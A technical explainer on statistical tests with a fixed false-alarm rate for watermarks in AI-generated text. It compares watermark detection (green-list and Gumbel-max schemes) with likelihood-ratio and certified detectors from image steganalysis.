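# Neyman-Pearson tests with a fixed false-alarm rate for watermarks in AI-generated text

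## Text watermarks and the two errors of a test

A text watermark is a statistical trace in a language model's choice of words that the holder of a secret key can test for. At many points in a text, several words would fit, and a watermarking program picks among them by a rule that looks random to anyone without the key.

Much of the research starts from two designs. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the first, now usually called the Gumbel-max watermark, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He developed it while on leave at OpenAI. Two months later Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) published the second, the green-list watermark, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's scheme, but Google DeepMind runs something very similar in its Gemini models, according to his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*.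 Anthropic's models released after 2 August 2026 use a version of Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, according to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026).

Checking a text for a watermark is a statistical test, which can wrongly flag a text that has no watermark or miss a watermark that is there. The classical theory of testing, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson set out in 1933, limits the probability of the first error and then makes the second as rare as possible within that limit. Researchers in image steganalysis, the detection of hidden data in pictures, have built detectors this way. How much of their work helps with text depends on how the watermark is added.

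### How a language model chooses a token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, "Hello, world!" might split into four tokens (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024, *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*). A model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, such as 32,000 for the LLaMA models and 50,257 for GPT-2.

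At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which changes with every token because it depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. The program then samples one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

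The uncertainty about the next token varies widely. After "Barack" the token "Obama" is close to certain, while the first word of a story could be almost anything. Entropy measures this uncertainty. Where entropy is near zero, a watermark can hardly change the choice of token without spoiling the text.

### The key and the context window

Both watermarks need numbers that look random but that a detector can recompute. Before generating each token, the program feeds the secret key and the last few tokens, called the context window, into a hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length number. That number seeds a random number generator, which supplies the pseudorandom values for the next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a window of one token, and their follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), allows any width h.

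A detector that holds the key and the text can repeat the computation at every position. It needs neither the model nor the prompt.

A watermark could instead derive its pseudorandom values from the key and each token's position in the text. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, point out that the detector would then lose its alignment with the text if someone deleted a sentence. With a context window, the detector realigns a few tokens after the edit. A wider window makes the values repeat less often, but each changed token then disturbs the values for more of the tokens that follow it.

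### The green-list watermark

This watermark has two settings, the share γ of the vocabulary it favours and the boost δ it gives to this share. For each token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model on the text so far and obtains the logits.
2. It computes the seed from the key and the context window.
3. With this seed it splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
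4. It adds δ to the logit of every green token.
5. It applies softmax and samples as usual.

The boost multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. Suppose the green tokens together hold a quarter of the model's probability, so their odds are 1 to 3. If δ is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, the odds become 3 to 3, and the next token is green with probability 1/2. But if "Obama" is red after "Barack", its logit is so far above the others that the model still chooses it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose a boost for this reason. A simpler version of their scheme forbids red tokens and would make the model write another word.

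The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens fall on it. In unmarked text, the expected share of green tokens is γ. In one example with γ = 0.25, a watermarked passage of 36 tokens contains 28 green tokens, compared with the 9 expected by chance.

### The Gumbel-max watermark

Aaronson's scheme keeps the model's probabilities and changes only how the program draws each token. The program computes a seed as before, but the generator supplies a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The program then computes U^(1/P) for each token, where P is the probability the model gives that token, and picks the token with the highest value.

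For example, suppose the model gives three candidate tokens probabilities P of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the generator assigns them pseudorandom numbers U of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. The values of U^(1/P) are about 0.32, 0.70 and 0.03, so the second token is chosen, although the model rated the first twice as likely. Averaged over many keys, however, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. Fernandez and colleagues prove this using the fact that, for a uniform U, −ln(U)/P follows an exponential distribution with rate P. The token with the highest U^(1/P) has the smallest −ln(U)/P, and among independent exponential variables, the chance of being the smallest is proportional to the rate. The rates add up to 1, so that chance is P.

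A watermark with this property is distortion-free, meaning that it leaves the model's output distribution unchanged when averaged over keys. The green-list watermark is not distortion-free, since it raises some probabilities and lowers others. For a fixed key and context, the Gumbel-max choice is fully determined, and the text can be detected because the chosen tokens tend to have a high U. The detector looks up the U of each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − U), which grows fast as U approaches 1. In text written without the key, the U of each token is a uniform random number.

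### The null hypothesis, the two errors and the p-value

The null hypothesis is that the text carries no watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues state it as the text being generated without knowledge of the red-list rule. This covers text from a human writer and text from another company's chatbot. If a student hands in an essay generated by an unwatermarked model, the null hypothesis is true, and a detector that flags the essay has raised a false alarm, even though the student didn't write it.

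A test declares a watermark when a text's score reaches a threshold. The false-alarm rate α, also called the Type I error rate or false positive rate, is the probability that the test declares a watermark when there is none. Power is the probability that it declares a watermark when there is one. The missed-detection rate, or Type II error rate, is one minus the power.

A text's p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a score at least as high as the one observed. A test with false-alarm rate α declares a watermark when the p-value is α or less. For the passage with 28 green tokens out of 36, Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. They use a normal approximation; the binomial formula gives roughly 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is still tiny. Both figures are calculated by assuming that the text is unwatermarked, so neither is the probability that it is unwatermarked.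 That probability also depends on how common watermarked texts are.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

A test can use any score, with a threshold chosen to keep the false-alarm rate below a given α. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) showed that the test with the highest power for a fixed α uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if marked divided by their probability if unmarked.

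By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a test that declares a watermark whenever the likelihood ratio reaches a constant k is a most powerful test, meaning that no other test with the same or a lower false-alarm rate has a higher probability of detecting the watermark. The constant k sets the false-alarm rate α, and a lower α requires a higher k.

A test is a list of outcomes on which it will declare a watermark. Each outcome on the list adds its probability under the null to the false-alarm rate, which is limited to α, and its probability when the mark is present to the power. The likelihood ratio is the power gained per unit of false-alarm probability, so the list should be filled with the highest-ratio outcomes first. Suppose someone replaces a few outcomes on such a list with others that have the same total probability under the null. Every outcome removed had a ratio of at least k, and every outcome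 added has a ratio below k, so the exchange reduces power. This is in substance the proof in the 1933 paper.

The argument needs both probabilities in full, marked and unmarked. Neyman and Pearson call a hypothesis that supplies such a complete probability law "simple".

### Ten tokens

Let a text have ten tokens, each green with probability 1/4 if the text is unmarked and with probability 1/2 if it is marked, independently of the others. Each green token then multiplies the likelihood ratio by (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, and each red token multiplies it by (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. For a text with k green tokens the ratio is

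2^k × (2/3)^(10−k) = (2/3)^10 × 3^k.

This formula depends only on k, not on the order of the colours, and each additional green token triples the ratio. Ranking texts by likelihood ratio is therefore the same as ranking them by the number of green tokens, so by the lemma this count is the most powerful statistic. The error rates follow from the binomial distribution.

| Declare a watermark at | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | False-alarm rate | Power |
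|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more green | 1.4 | 0.224 | 0.828 |
| 5 or more green | 4.2 | 0.078 | 0.623 |
| 6 or more green | 12.6 | 0.020 | 0.377 |
| 7 or more green | 37.9 | 0.0035 | 0.172 |

With a threshold of six green tokens, the test wrongly flags about one unmarked text in fifty and detects a little over a third of the marked ones. The test given by the lemma has more power than a rule that checks only the first three tokens and declares a watermark if all three are green. That rule has a similar false-alarm rate of 1/64, or about 0.016, but its power is only 1/8.

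The tester does not need to know that the green probability under the mark is 1/2. As long as this probability is the same for all ten tokens and exceeds 1/4, the ratio rises with the count, so the same thresholds remain the best ones. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) describes the green-list watermark in these terms, with one probability γ for unmarked text, a higher one for marked text and a threshold on the count.

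Real text breaks the condition that all tokens share one green probability. With γ = 1/4 and the boost of 1.1 from above, consider a position where a single token holds 99 percent of the model's probability and the remainder is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. Averaged over all possible green lists, the token there is green with probability about 0.255 in marked text, against 0.25 in unmarked text. Finding a green token instead of a red one should therefore raise the likelihood ratio by a factor of only about 1.03, compared with 3 in the ten-token example. A plain count treats both positions alike. The likelihood ratio would give each token its own weight, and recent detectors try to approximate this. *TextSeal* (2026), for instance, weights each token's score by its entropy. *ChainMark* (Li-Chen and Kim, 2026) derives a weighted ratio of this kind for its own watermark, but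 unlike a plain count, this ratio requires access to the language model.

### Which error to fix first

Neyman and Pearson wrote that the choice between the two errors depends on their consequences, and compared it to a court that must weigh convicting an innocent man against acquitting a guilty one. With text watermarks, the consequences are fairly clear once a flag can lead to an accusation. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a student whom a detector falsely marks as a cheat. The student has no good way to answer the charge, because only the key holder can redo the computation. If the detector misses a watermark, the teacher is in the same position as without a detector. Li-Chen and Kim also treat the false positive as the more harmful error, and fix its rate.

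Fixing the false-alarm rate is also more practical because power depends on things the tester does not control, such as the text's length, its entropy, and whether someone has edited it. Aaronson conceded in 2022 that paraphrasing the text with a second AI would defeat the watermark. Nobody can therefore promise that a detector will catch a given share of marked texts in real use, whereas a promise about false alarms concerns only unmarked text.

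An α of 0.020 is far too high for accusations, since a university that tested 5,000 honest essays at this rate should expect to flag about a hundred of them. Longer texts allow a much lower α. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold for a nominal false-alarm rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. With half the vocabulary green and a boost of 2, they still detected 98.4 percent of watermarked passages of 200 tokens, and most of the passages they missed had low entropy.

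The false-alarm rate α, however small, describes only how often the test gives false alarms in the long run. Neyman and Pearson stated that such a rule cannot show whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case, which is what a disciplinary board has to decide.

### With and without the key

In image steganalysis, the analyst also has to decide between marked and unmarked, but with less information. A sender may have changed some pixel values slightly to hide a message. The analyst has no key and does not know the message, so cannot tell which pixels to check or what values to expect. The analyst can only test whether the picture looks unaltered, which requires a model of the cover, meaning the picture as it would be without hidden data. An error in that model causes an error in the false-alarm rate.

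The holder of a watermark key asks a narrower question, which is whether the text agrees with the numbers that the key generates. If the writer had no access to the key, any agreement is due to chance, and the randomness of the key determines how much to expect, whatever the text's subject or style. Someone without the key lacks this advantage and, as Desyatirikov notes, faces the different question of whether a model is watermarked at all.

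The steganalyst has to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if unmarked, and usually the numerator as well. The key holder knows the denominator for the colours of the tokens, but the numerator is hard to compute for text because it depends on next-token distributions that the detector does not normally have access to.

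## How image steganalysis fixes its false-alarm rate, and what estimation costs

A simple way to hide a message in a picture is to write it into the last binary digit of the pixel values, the least significant bit (LSB). In a greyscale picture with 256 levels of brightness, this changes a pixel by at most one level, which nobody can see. Most downloadable steganography programs use the LSB. Police who search large numbers of files for such messages need a detector whose false-alarm rate they know in advance.

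In *Statistical Detection of LSB Matching Using Hypothesis Testing Theory*, Cogranne, Zitzmann and colleagues (2012) designed a test for LSB matching, a common way to hide data in images. They derived the most powerful test for pictures with known statistical properties and calculated its two error rates. Then they adapted it to ordinary photographs, whose properties an analyst has to estimate. The error rates held in theory and in simulation, but they were not guaranteed for the photographs. The researchers had chosen not to use machine learning because such detectors need training and nobody could calculate their error probabilities from theory.

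### What LSB matching does to a pixel

The sender first compresses or encrypts the message, so that its bits look random, and assigns them to pixels. If a pixel's last bit already equals the message bit, which happens half the time, the sender leaves the pixel alone. Otherwise the sender adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. For example, a pixel with the value 130 has a last bit of 0, so it stays at 130 to carry a 0 and becomes 129 or 131 to carry a 1.

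The related method, LSB replacement, would always turn 130 into 131 and 131 into 130. Values then move only within fixed pairs, a pattern that detectors can look for. LSB matching lacks this pattern and is much harder to detect.

The embedding rate R is the number of message bits per pixel. Since half of the bits need no change, the program changes a fraction R/2 of the pixels.

The test also needs a model of the cover. Cogranne and colleagues treat the intensity that the camera records at each pixel as an expected value θ plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Both θ and σ differ from pixel to pixel. The camera then rounds the intensity to the nearest whole number, so an unmarked pixel has the value k with probability

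p[k] = Φ((k + ½ − θ)/σ) − Φ((k − ½ − θ)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

After embedding, a pixel has the value k if it had this value before and the program left it alone, or if it was one level away and moved in the right direction. A move in each direction has probability R/4, which gives

q[k] = (1 − R/2) p[k] + (R/4) (p[k − 1] + p[k + 1]).

Increases and decreases are equally likely, so the average stays the same, but the variance rises by R/2, which is the small change the detector has to find.

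### The likelihood ratio of a pixel

If the tester knows θ, σ and R, both hypotheses are complete probability laws, and the most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio. The model treats pixels as independent, so the ratio for the whole picture is the product of q[z]/p[z] over the observed pixel values z. For one pixel this is

1 − R/2 + (R/2) Λ(z), with Λ(z) = (p[z − 1] + p[z + 1]) / (2 p[z]).

Λ is the likelihood ratio that would apply if the program had changed every pixel. This corresponds to R = 2, which no real message reaches, but it makes the formulas simpler. Apart from a small effect of the rounding,

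Λ(z) = exp(−1/(2σ²)) × cosh((z − θ)/σ²).

The function cosh equals 1 at zero and grows equally in both directions.

| Distance of the pixel value from θ | Λ for σ = 1 | Λ for σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 1.14 |

A pixel is evidence for a message if it is far from its expected value and against one if it is close. In noisy areas, each pixel provides very little evidence either way. At an embedding rate of 0.5, only a quarter of the pixels have changed, so even the highest ratio in the table shrinks from 6.11 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 6.11, or about 2.3.

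### One threshold for every picture

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Cogranne and colleagues give each pixel the score ln(2 cosh((z − θ)/σ²)), which is ln Λ without the part that does not depend on z. The total of these scores tends to be higher in some pictures than in others, whether or not they contain a message, because it depends on θ and σ. With both known, however, the tester can calculate what to expect from an unmarked picture. Let μ₀ be the expected score per pixel and s₀² the variance per pixel, each averaged over the N pixels. The standardized score is then

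S = (total score − N μ₀) / (s₀ √N).

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal, even if the terms have different distributions, as long as no small group of terms dominates the sum. In an unmarked picture, S therefore follows the standard normal distribution, and declaring a message whenever S exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − α) gives a false-alarm rate of α. This threshold is 1.28 for α = 0.1, 2.33 for 0.01, 3.09 for 0.001 and 4.75 for one in a million.

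The same threshold applies to every picture because the standardization has removed the picture's own properties. It also applies at every embedding rate, since false alarms occur only on unmarked pictures, which have nothing embedded in them.

The theorem holds exactly only in the limit of infinitely many pixels, but the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 image are enough for a good approximation at moderate values of α. Texts provide far less data, which is why the normal approximation was so inaccurate for Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 36-token passage.

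### The formula for power

A message moves S upwards. If μ_R and s_R are the mean and standard deviation of the pixel scores at embedding rate R, the average of S rises from 0 to D = √N (μ_R − μ₀)/s₀, and

power = 1 − Φ((s₀/s_R) × (Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − D)).

The difference μ_R − μ₀ is R/2 times the difference that would result from changing every pixel. (The theorem as printed has R in this place, which does not fit the authors' own formula for the mean.)

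For noise that is the same everywhere, with σ of about 2 or more, D is approximately R√N/(2√2 σ²). In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with one message bit for every ten pixels, the message moves S by about 4.5 when σ = 2, but by only 1.1 when σ = 4. Fixing the false-alarm rate at α = 0.001 puts the threshold at 3.09 in both cases, so the power is a little over 90 percent with σ = 2 and between 2 and 3 percent with σ = 4.

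A message of L bits has R = L/N, so D grows with L/√N. As pictures get larger, detection becomes certain if the message grows faster than the square root of the number of pixels. If the message grows more slowly, the power falls to α, which is no better than declaring messages at random. Researchers call this the square root law of steganographic capacity.

The score assumes R = 2, whatever the true rate. A tester who knew the true rate could instead use the exact likelihood ratio for it. Cogranne and colleagues compared the two tests in 50,000 simulations at R = 0.1, using a 128-by-128-pixel crop of *Lena*, a standard test picture, and found that assuming R = 2 lost negligible power. They did not prove that their test is the most powerful at every rate.

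### From one simulated picture to real photographs

The power formula was tested on a single photograph, analysed 50,000 times with fresh Gaussian noise (σ = 1) added before each run and one message bit hidden per pixel. The measured power matched the theory almost perfectly at false-alarm rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. A simulation of this size cannot check much lower rates, because even a rate of 0.001 would produce only about 50 false alarms in 50,000 runs without a message.

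Using one photograph was essential because its pixels had the same expected values and the same added noise in every run, which kept the average and spread of the score constant. The authors acknowledge that this artificially avoids the problem of standardizing the score for different pictures.

When a photograph comes from an unknown camera, the analyst has one observed value per pixel and must estimate both θ and σ from the picture itself. Cogranne and colleagues predict each pixel from its eight neighbours, using a filter from the weighted stego-image method, which other researchers had developed for LSB replacement. The filter gives each of the four direct neighbours a weight of ½ and each of the four diagonal ones a weight of −¼. They estimate the noise from the spread of the surrounding pixels, and add ¼ to the estimated variance because the score would otherwise become unstable in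 flat areas.

The resulting score still separates pictures with and without messages, but the estimates are too poor for calculating its null distribution. The detector subtracts a rough approximation of the score's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation, because this division was found to be capable of even making detection worse. The score's spread and the error left in its mean therefore differ from picture to picture, so a threshold of Φ⁻¹(1 − α) no longer gives the false-alarm rate α.

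A small error in the estimated variance can raise the false-alarm rate far above its nominal value. In the example with σ = 2 and one message bit per ten pixels, the message raises the pixel variance from 4 to 4.05, or by 1.25 percent. If the picture contains no message but the analyst underestimates the variance by 1 percent at every pixel, S rises by about 3.6, and a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.001 flags the picture about 70 percent of the time. Even an error of 0.1 percent triples the rate to about 0.003. The problem is worse in larger pictures, because the effect of a given percentage error grows with √N, just as the effect of a message does.

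The message also alters the neighbouring pixels that the analyst uses to estimate the noise, which makes the image seem noisier than the cover was. With LSB replacement, the analyst can avoid this by discarding the last bit of each pixel before estimating. But LSB matching can change the other bits too. For instance, adding 1 to 127 changes all eight.

On real photographs, the likelihood ratio therefore supplied a good score but not a threshold, and the researchers had to measure error rates by counting. They used 10,000 pictures from BOSSbase, a collection assembled for a steganalysis contest, and 1,488 raw images from the Dresden Image Database. At every false-alarm rate, and at all the embedding rates they tried (0.25 to 1), their test detected more messages than two leading detectors based on the picture's histogram.

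At a rate of 0.5, the power was slightly higher on BOSSbase than on Dresden, even though the Dresden pictures are larger. The authors attribute this to earlier downsizing of the BOSSbase pictures, which can make neighbouring pixels more alike and the filter more accurate.

Cogranne and Florent Retraint published another test for LSB matching in 2013 and modeled its score on raw camera images as normally distributed. Levecque, Klein and colleagues write in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)* that the test relies on knowing the message length, and that its noise estimates are reliable only if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Images from many sources do not meet this condition.

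### Messages of unknown length

An analyst rarely knows how long a hidden message might be, so the hypothesis that an image contains one covers many probability distributions. Dabeer, Sullivan and colleagues (2004) examined this problem for LSB replacement in *Detection of Hiding in the Least Significant Bit*. They first assumed that the analyst knows the distribution of the cover image's pixel values and wants to detect every hiding rate above some minimum.

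They proved that, for large amounts of data and low hiding rates, the tester should design the likelihood ratio test for the minimum rate. This is the least favourable case, where the test has its lowest power, but no other test with the same false-alarm rate has higher power there. In simulations, the result was also useful at higher hiding rates.

Low hiding rates remain hard to detect with any test. Dabeer and colleagues calculated that halving the hiding rate requires four times as much data for the same performance. The formula for LSB matching gives the same result, since D depends on R√N.

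An unknown hiding rate reduces power but does not change the false-alarm rate. An unknown cover distribution affects both, and Dabeer and colleagues tried two ways of dealing with it. The first compares the picture's histogram with all the histograms that hiding at or above the minimum rate could produce. This requires no knowledge of the cover, but it works only if the minimum rate is high enough, because otherwise an untouched picture's histogram could also be one of these histograms. The second estimates the cover's histogram from the inspected picture and uses the estimate in the likelihood ratio.

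They tested practical detectors of the second kind on 4,000 aerial images. These detected more than Stegdetect, an existing program based on histograms, and their thresholds transferred better from one picture to another. But the older RS method still performed better than these detectors. It uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels, while a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are.

### A formula that also helps the sender

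More recent hiding programs are content-adaptive, meaning they change pixels more often where the picture is noisy. In *Content-Adaptive Steganography by Minimizing Statistical Detectability*, Sedighi, Cogranne and Fridrich (2016) modelled the cover as Gaussian noise with locally estimated variances and derived a closed formula for the power of the most powerful detector of such changes.

Suppose a program raises pixel n by 1 with probability βₙ and lowers it by 1 with the same probability. If the noise is not too small, a message moves the best standardized score by

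D = √(2 Σ βₙ²/σₙ⁴),

and the power is 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − D). With βₙ = R/4 and equal noise everywhere, this gives the same value of D as before. A pixel with twice the standard deviation can have four times the probability of a change and still contribute the same amount to D.

A sender can use the formula to spread a message in the way that minimizes D, or to stop adding data when D reaches a limit. Sedighi, Cogranne and Fridrich considered such a sender and estimated how much data each picture can safely hold. The formula also gives analysts a benchmark for the detectors they train. But the formula holds only within the Gaussian model and still requires the variance of every pixel.

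### Fixing the false-alarm rate of a trained detector

Analysts can model the output of a trained detector instead of the pixels. For some years the standard detector was an ensemble of weak classifiers that decided by majority vote. Cogranne and Fridrich (2015), in *Modeling and Extending the Ensemble Classifier for Steganalysis of Digital Images*, replaced the vote with a likelihood ratio test based on a statistical model of the ensemble.

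The new test is linear and as accurate as the original ensemble, and the analyst can train it to meet a chosen false-alarm rate. Cogranne and Fridrich extended it to messages of unknown length and to pictures that may have been altered by any of several hiding methods. Their results on real images agreed closely with the theory. A model of the detector's scores is easier to fit than a model of the pixels, because thousands of sample covers provide example scores for pictures with no hidden message.

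Neural networks have since become the dominant detectors. Each network computes a number φ for a picture and flags the picture as carrying a message if φ is above 0. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, gives similar weight to false alarms and missed messages, and the user raises the threshold afterwards if false alarms are too frequent. In *MODE*, Butora and Bas build the limit on false alarms into the training. At each step they estimate the value τ that φ exceeds for only a share α of the covers, and apply the cross-entropy loss to φ − τ instead of φ.

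Estimating τ is difficult because a network processes only a few pictures at a time. An earlier method, Pat&Mat, needs about 10/α pictures per step, or 10,000 for α = 0.001, but the graphics processor Butora and Bas used holds at most 64. They trained with small batches and added the two highest-scoring covers from the whole training set to each one. They then estimated τ with a straight-line approximation through the top scores. Another earlier method, DeepTopPush, uses only the highest cover score as its threshold.

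The comparison used 7,000 BOSSbase pictures for training and 2,000 for testing. HILL and UERD are content-adaptive hiding methods, and the numbers after "JPEG" are compression quality settings.

| Hidden messages | Cross-entropy | DeepTopPush | Pat&Mat | MODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HILL, uncompressed | 35.1% | 45.1% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| UERD, JPEG 75 | 49.5% | 55.3% | 58.9% | 55.3% |
| UERD, JPEG 95 | 15.4% | 13.2% | 18.3% | 18.2% |
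| UERD, JPEG 100 | 22.5% | 36.0% | 31.8% | 37.0% |

The table gives the power at a measured false-alarm rate of 0.001. Pat&Mat and MODE were trained for that rate. Training for few false alarms clearly helped, but no method was best in every case.

The measured rate is uncertain. With 2,000 covers, a false-alarm rate of 0.001 means two false alarms, so the threshold depends on a few images. If two of the 2,000 covers exceed a given threshold, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate extends from about 0.0001 to 0.0036. Butora and Bas call for larger experiments. Levecque and colleagues point out that an analyst would need more than ten billion covers to confirm a rate of one in a billion by counting.

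### Cover-source mismatch

Even a very large sample describes only pictures like those in it. Analysts call it cover-source mismatch when the pictures they test come from a different source than the ones they trained the detector on. Two pictures can look alike and still differ in their fine noise, which is also where a hidden message shows up.

A difference in a single processing step can be enough to make a detector unreliable. In one experiment with UERD messages in JPEG pictures, the training and test pictures differed only in how strongly the developing software had removed noise. A linear classifier trained on pictures without denoising made errors on 5 percent of similar pictures, but on 77 percent of strongly denoised ones. A classifier trained on denoised pictures made errors on 0.18 percent of denoised pictures and 48 percent of pictures without denoising, close to the 50 percent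 expected from guessing.

These figures combine false alarms and missed messages. If both errors have equal weight, an average of 77 percent means the false-alarm rate was at least 54 percent, since the missed-detection rate cannot exceed 100 percent. A threshold that gives few false alarms on one source can therefore flag more than half of the clean images from another.

*Steganalysis into the Wild* found that two sets of pictures behave as different sources mainly because of how the raw images were processed, and less because of the sensor or the shooting conditions. Giboulot, Bas and colleagues varied the sensor model, the light sensitivity setting, the processing and the content, and found that deep-learning detectors are still very sensitive to mismatch.

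Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues (2020) compared two remedies in *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis*. An analyst can train one detector on a wide variety of sources, or use a classifier to identify a picture's source and then apply a detector trained for that source. Both can reduce errors, but neither can guarantee a false-alarm rate for a picture whose processing was not represented in the training data.

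### JPEG rounding errors as a nearly known null distribution

For JPEG images saved at quality factor 100, the highest setting, analysts have found a quantity that depends very little on the source. A JPEG program converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 frequency coefficients, divides them by fixed step sizes, and rounds the results to whole numbers. At quality factor 100, all the step sizes equal 1, so the program only rounds the coefficients. According to Levecque and colleagues, about 15 percent of the images uploaded to Flickr have this quality factor.

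When the analyst decompresses such a file, the pixel values are no longer whole numbers, because each contains a mixture of the 64 rounding errors from its block. Because the original pixels were whole numbers, a decompressed value's distance from the nearest whole number depends only on these errors, whatever the picture shows.

A rounding error is roughly uniform between −½ and ½, with variance 1/12. By the central limit theorem, the combination of 64 such errors is close to a Gaussian with the same variance. The analyst sees only the combined error's distance from the nearest whole number, which follows a wrapped Gaussian distribution. A hidden message changes some coefficients by 1, which increases the variance. Jan Butora and Jessica Fridrich introduced this detection method in 2019.

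Levecque, Butora and colleagues, in *Vers une stéganalyse certifiée pour des images JPEG*, state three conditions for a certified false-alarm rate. The analyst needs a quantity that is insensitive to a change of source, responds to any form of embedding, and has a test with a known distribution. Rounding errors come close to meeting all three, which puts the analyst in nearly the same position as the holder of a watermark key when fixing a false-alarm rate.

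To exploit this, Levecque, Klein and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. Unlike the likelihood ratio, it does not require a description of marked pictures, so the message length can be unknown. They ran the test separately for each of the 64 pixel positions in a block and multiplied the smallest p-value by 64, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α.

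On a million synthetic pictures with independent random pixels, the false-alarm rate stayed within this limit. On 70,000 unmarked photographs from ALASKA, a database covering many cameras and processing methods, the rate exceeded the limit. In smooth areas, the rounding errors of neighbouring pixels and blocks are correlated, and their variance differs slightly between the corners and the middle of a block.

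The French paper identified another deviation from the model. Of the 64 coefficients in a block, eight have rounding errors that depend on one another. Four of these errors can only be multiples of ⅛, because their coefficients are whole numbers divided by 8. Correcting the model and using only one block in four kept the false-alarm rate under control down to about 0.001.

Levecque, Klein and colleagues went further and discarded all blocks whose pixel values vary little. They also replaced the theoretical distribution with a reference sample of 75,000 rounding errors for each position, taken from about 100 covers. On the ALASKA photographs, the false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit, even for limits below 10⁻⁴. About 3 percent of the pictures had too few usable blocks for a decision. The method again needed sample covers to estimate the null distribution, but as few as 15 were enough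 to keep the guarantee.

Controlling false alarms greatly reduced the test's power. At low false-alarm rates, it detected far fewer messages than a simple score based on the variance of the rounding errors, though that score came with no comparable guarantee. The approach is also limited to quality factors 99 and 100, and senders can adapt to it. *Side-Informed Steganography for JPEG Images by Modeling Decompressed Images* (Butora and Bas, 2022) presents a hiding method that preserves the statistics of the decompressed picture, and one version of it is highly robust against detection from rounding errors.

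## How the secret key makes the null distribution known

The holder of a watermark key can use the randomness of the key to fix the false-alarm rate, whereas an image analyst needs a model or sample covers. The key holder treats the text as fixed and calculates how its score would vary across possible keys.

### A fixed text and a random key

If a text was written without the key, some keys would put a given token on the green list at its position and others would put it on the red list. The share of keys that make the token green is γ, whether the word is rare or common, because the program splits the vocabulary without regard to meaning or frequency. If the text has T tokens and their colours are independent, the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution with T draws and probability γ, regardless of the author's language, style or subject.

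Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026), in *AutoMark*, formalize this as a requirement called soundness over the key. For every text and every α, the probability that a randomly drawn key gives the text a p-value of α or less must be at most α. They write that most earlier watermarks meet this requirement, which distinguishes them from detectors that look for signs of AI writing in unwatermarked text. The error rate of such a detector depends on who wrote the text.

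The same reasoning works for watermarks without a green list. Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026), in *ClockMark*, describe one that also carries a b-bit message. The detector uses the key to compute b independent standard normal numbers for each pair of neighbouring tokens. It adds these up over the N distinct pairs in the text, which gives b sums, each with variance N. It then adds the squares of these sums and divides by N. For any fixed text written without the key, whatever its length, the result follows the chi-squared distribution with b degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of b squared independent standard normal numbers.

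*MarkTune* (2025) deals with a watermark in the model itself, where the key is a long list of Gaussian random numbers. The detector uses an unmarked reference model to compute a direction from the text, then measures how far the key points in that direction. For any fixed text the direction is fixed, so the standardized score follows a standard normal distribution. The developers can retrain the marked model to improve its writing without affecting the false-alarm rate, because the reference model and the scoring method stay the same.

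### The lady tasting tea

Statisticians call this kind of test a randomization test. In a famous example, Ronald Fisher wanted to check whether a lady could tell by taste if the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. He prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. The lady had to pick out the four with the milk first.

There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight. If the lady cannot taste the difference, her chance of picking the right four is 1/70, or 1.4 percent. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, point out that this is true even if she favors certain patterns, such as always choosing the first four cups. Whatever she answers, the experimenter's random order matches it with probability 1/70.

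Someone who writes an unmarked text is like the lady in Fisher's tea-tasting experiment. Writers strongly prefer certain words, and nobody can describe these preferences completely, but the null distribution is known without such a description because the key is random, like the order of the cups.

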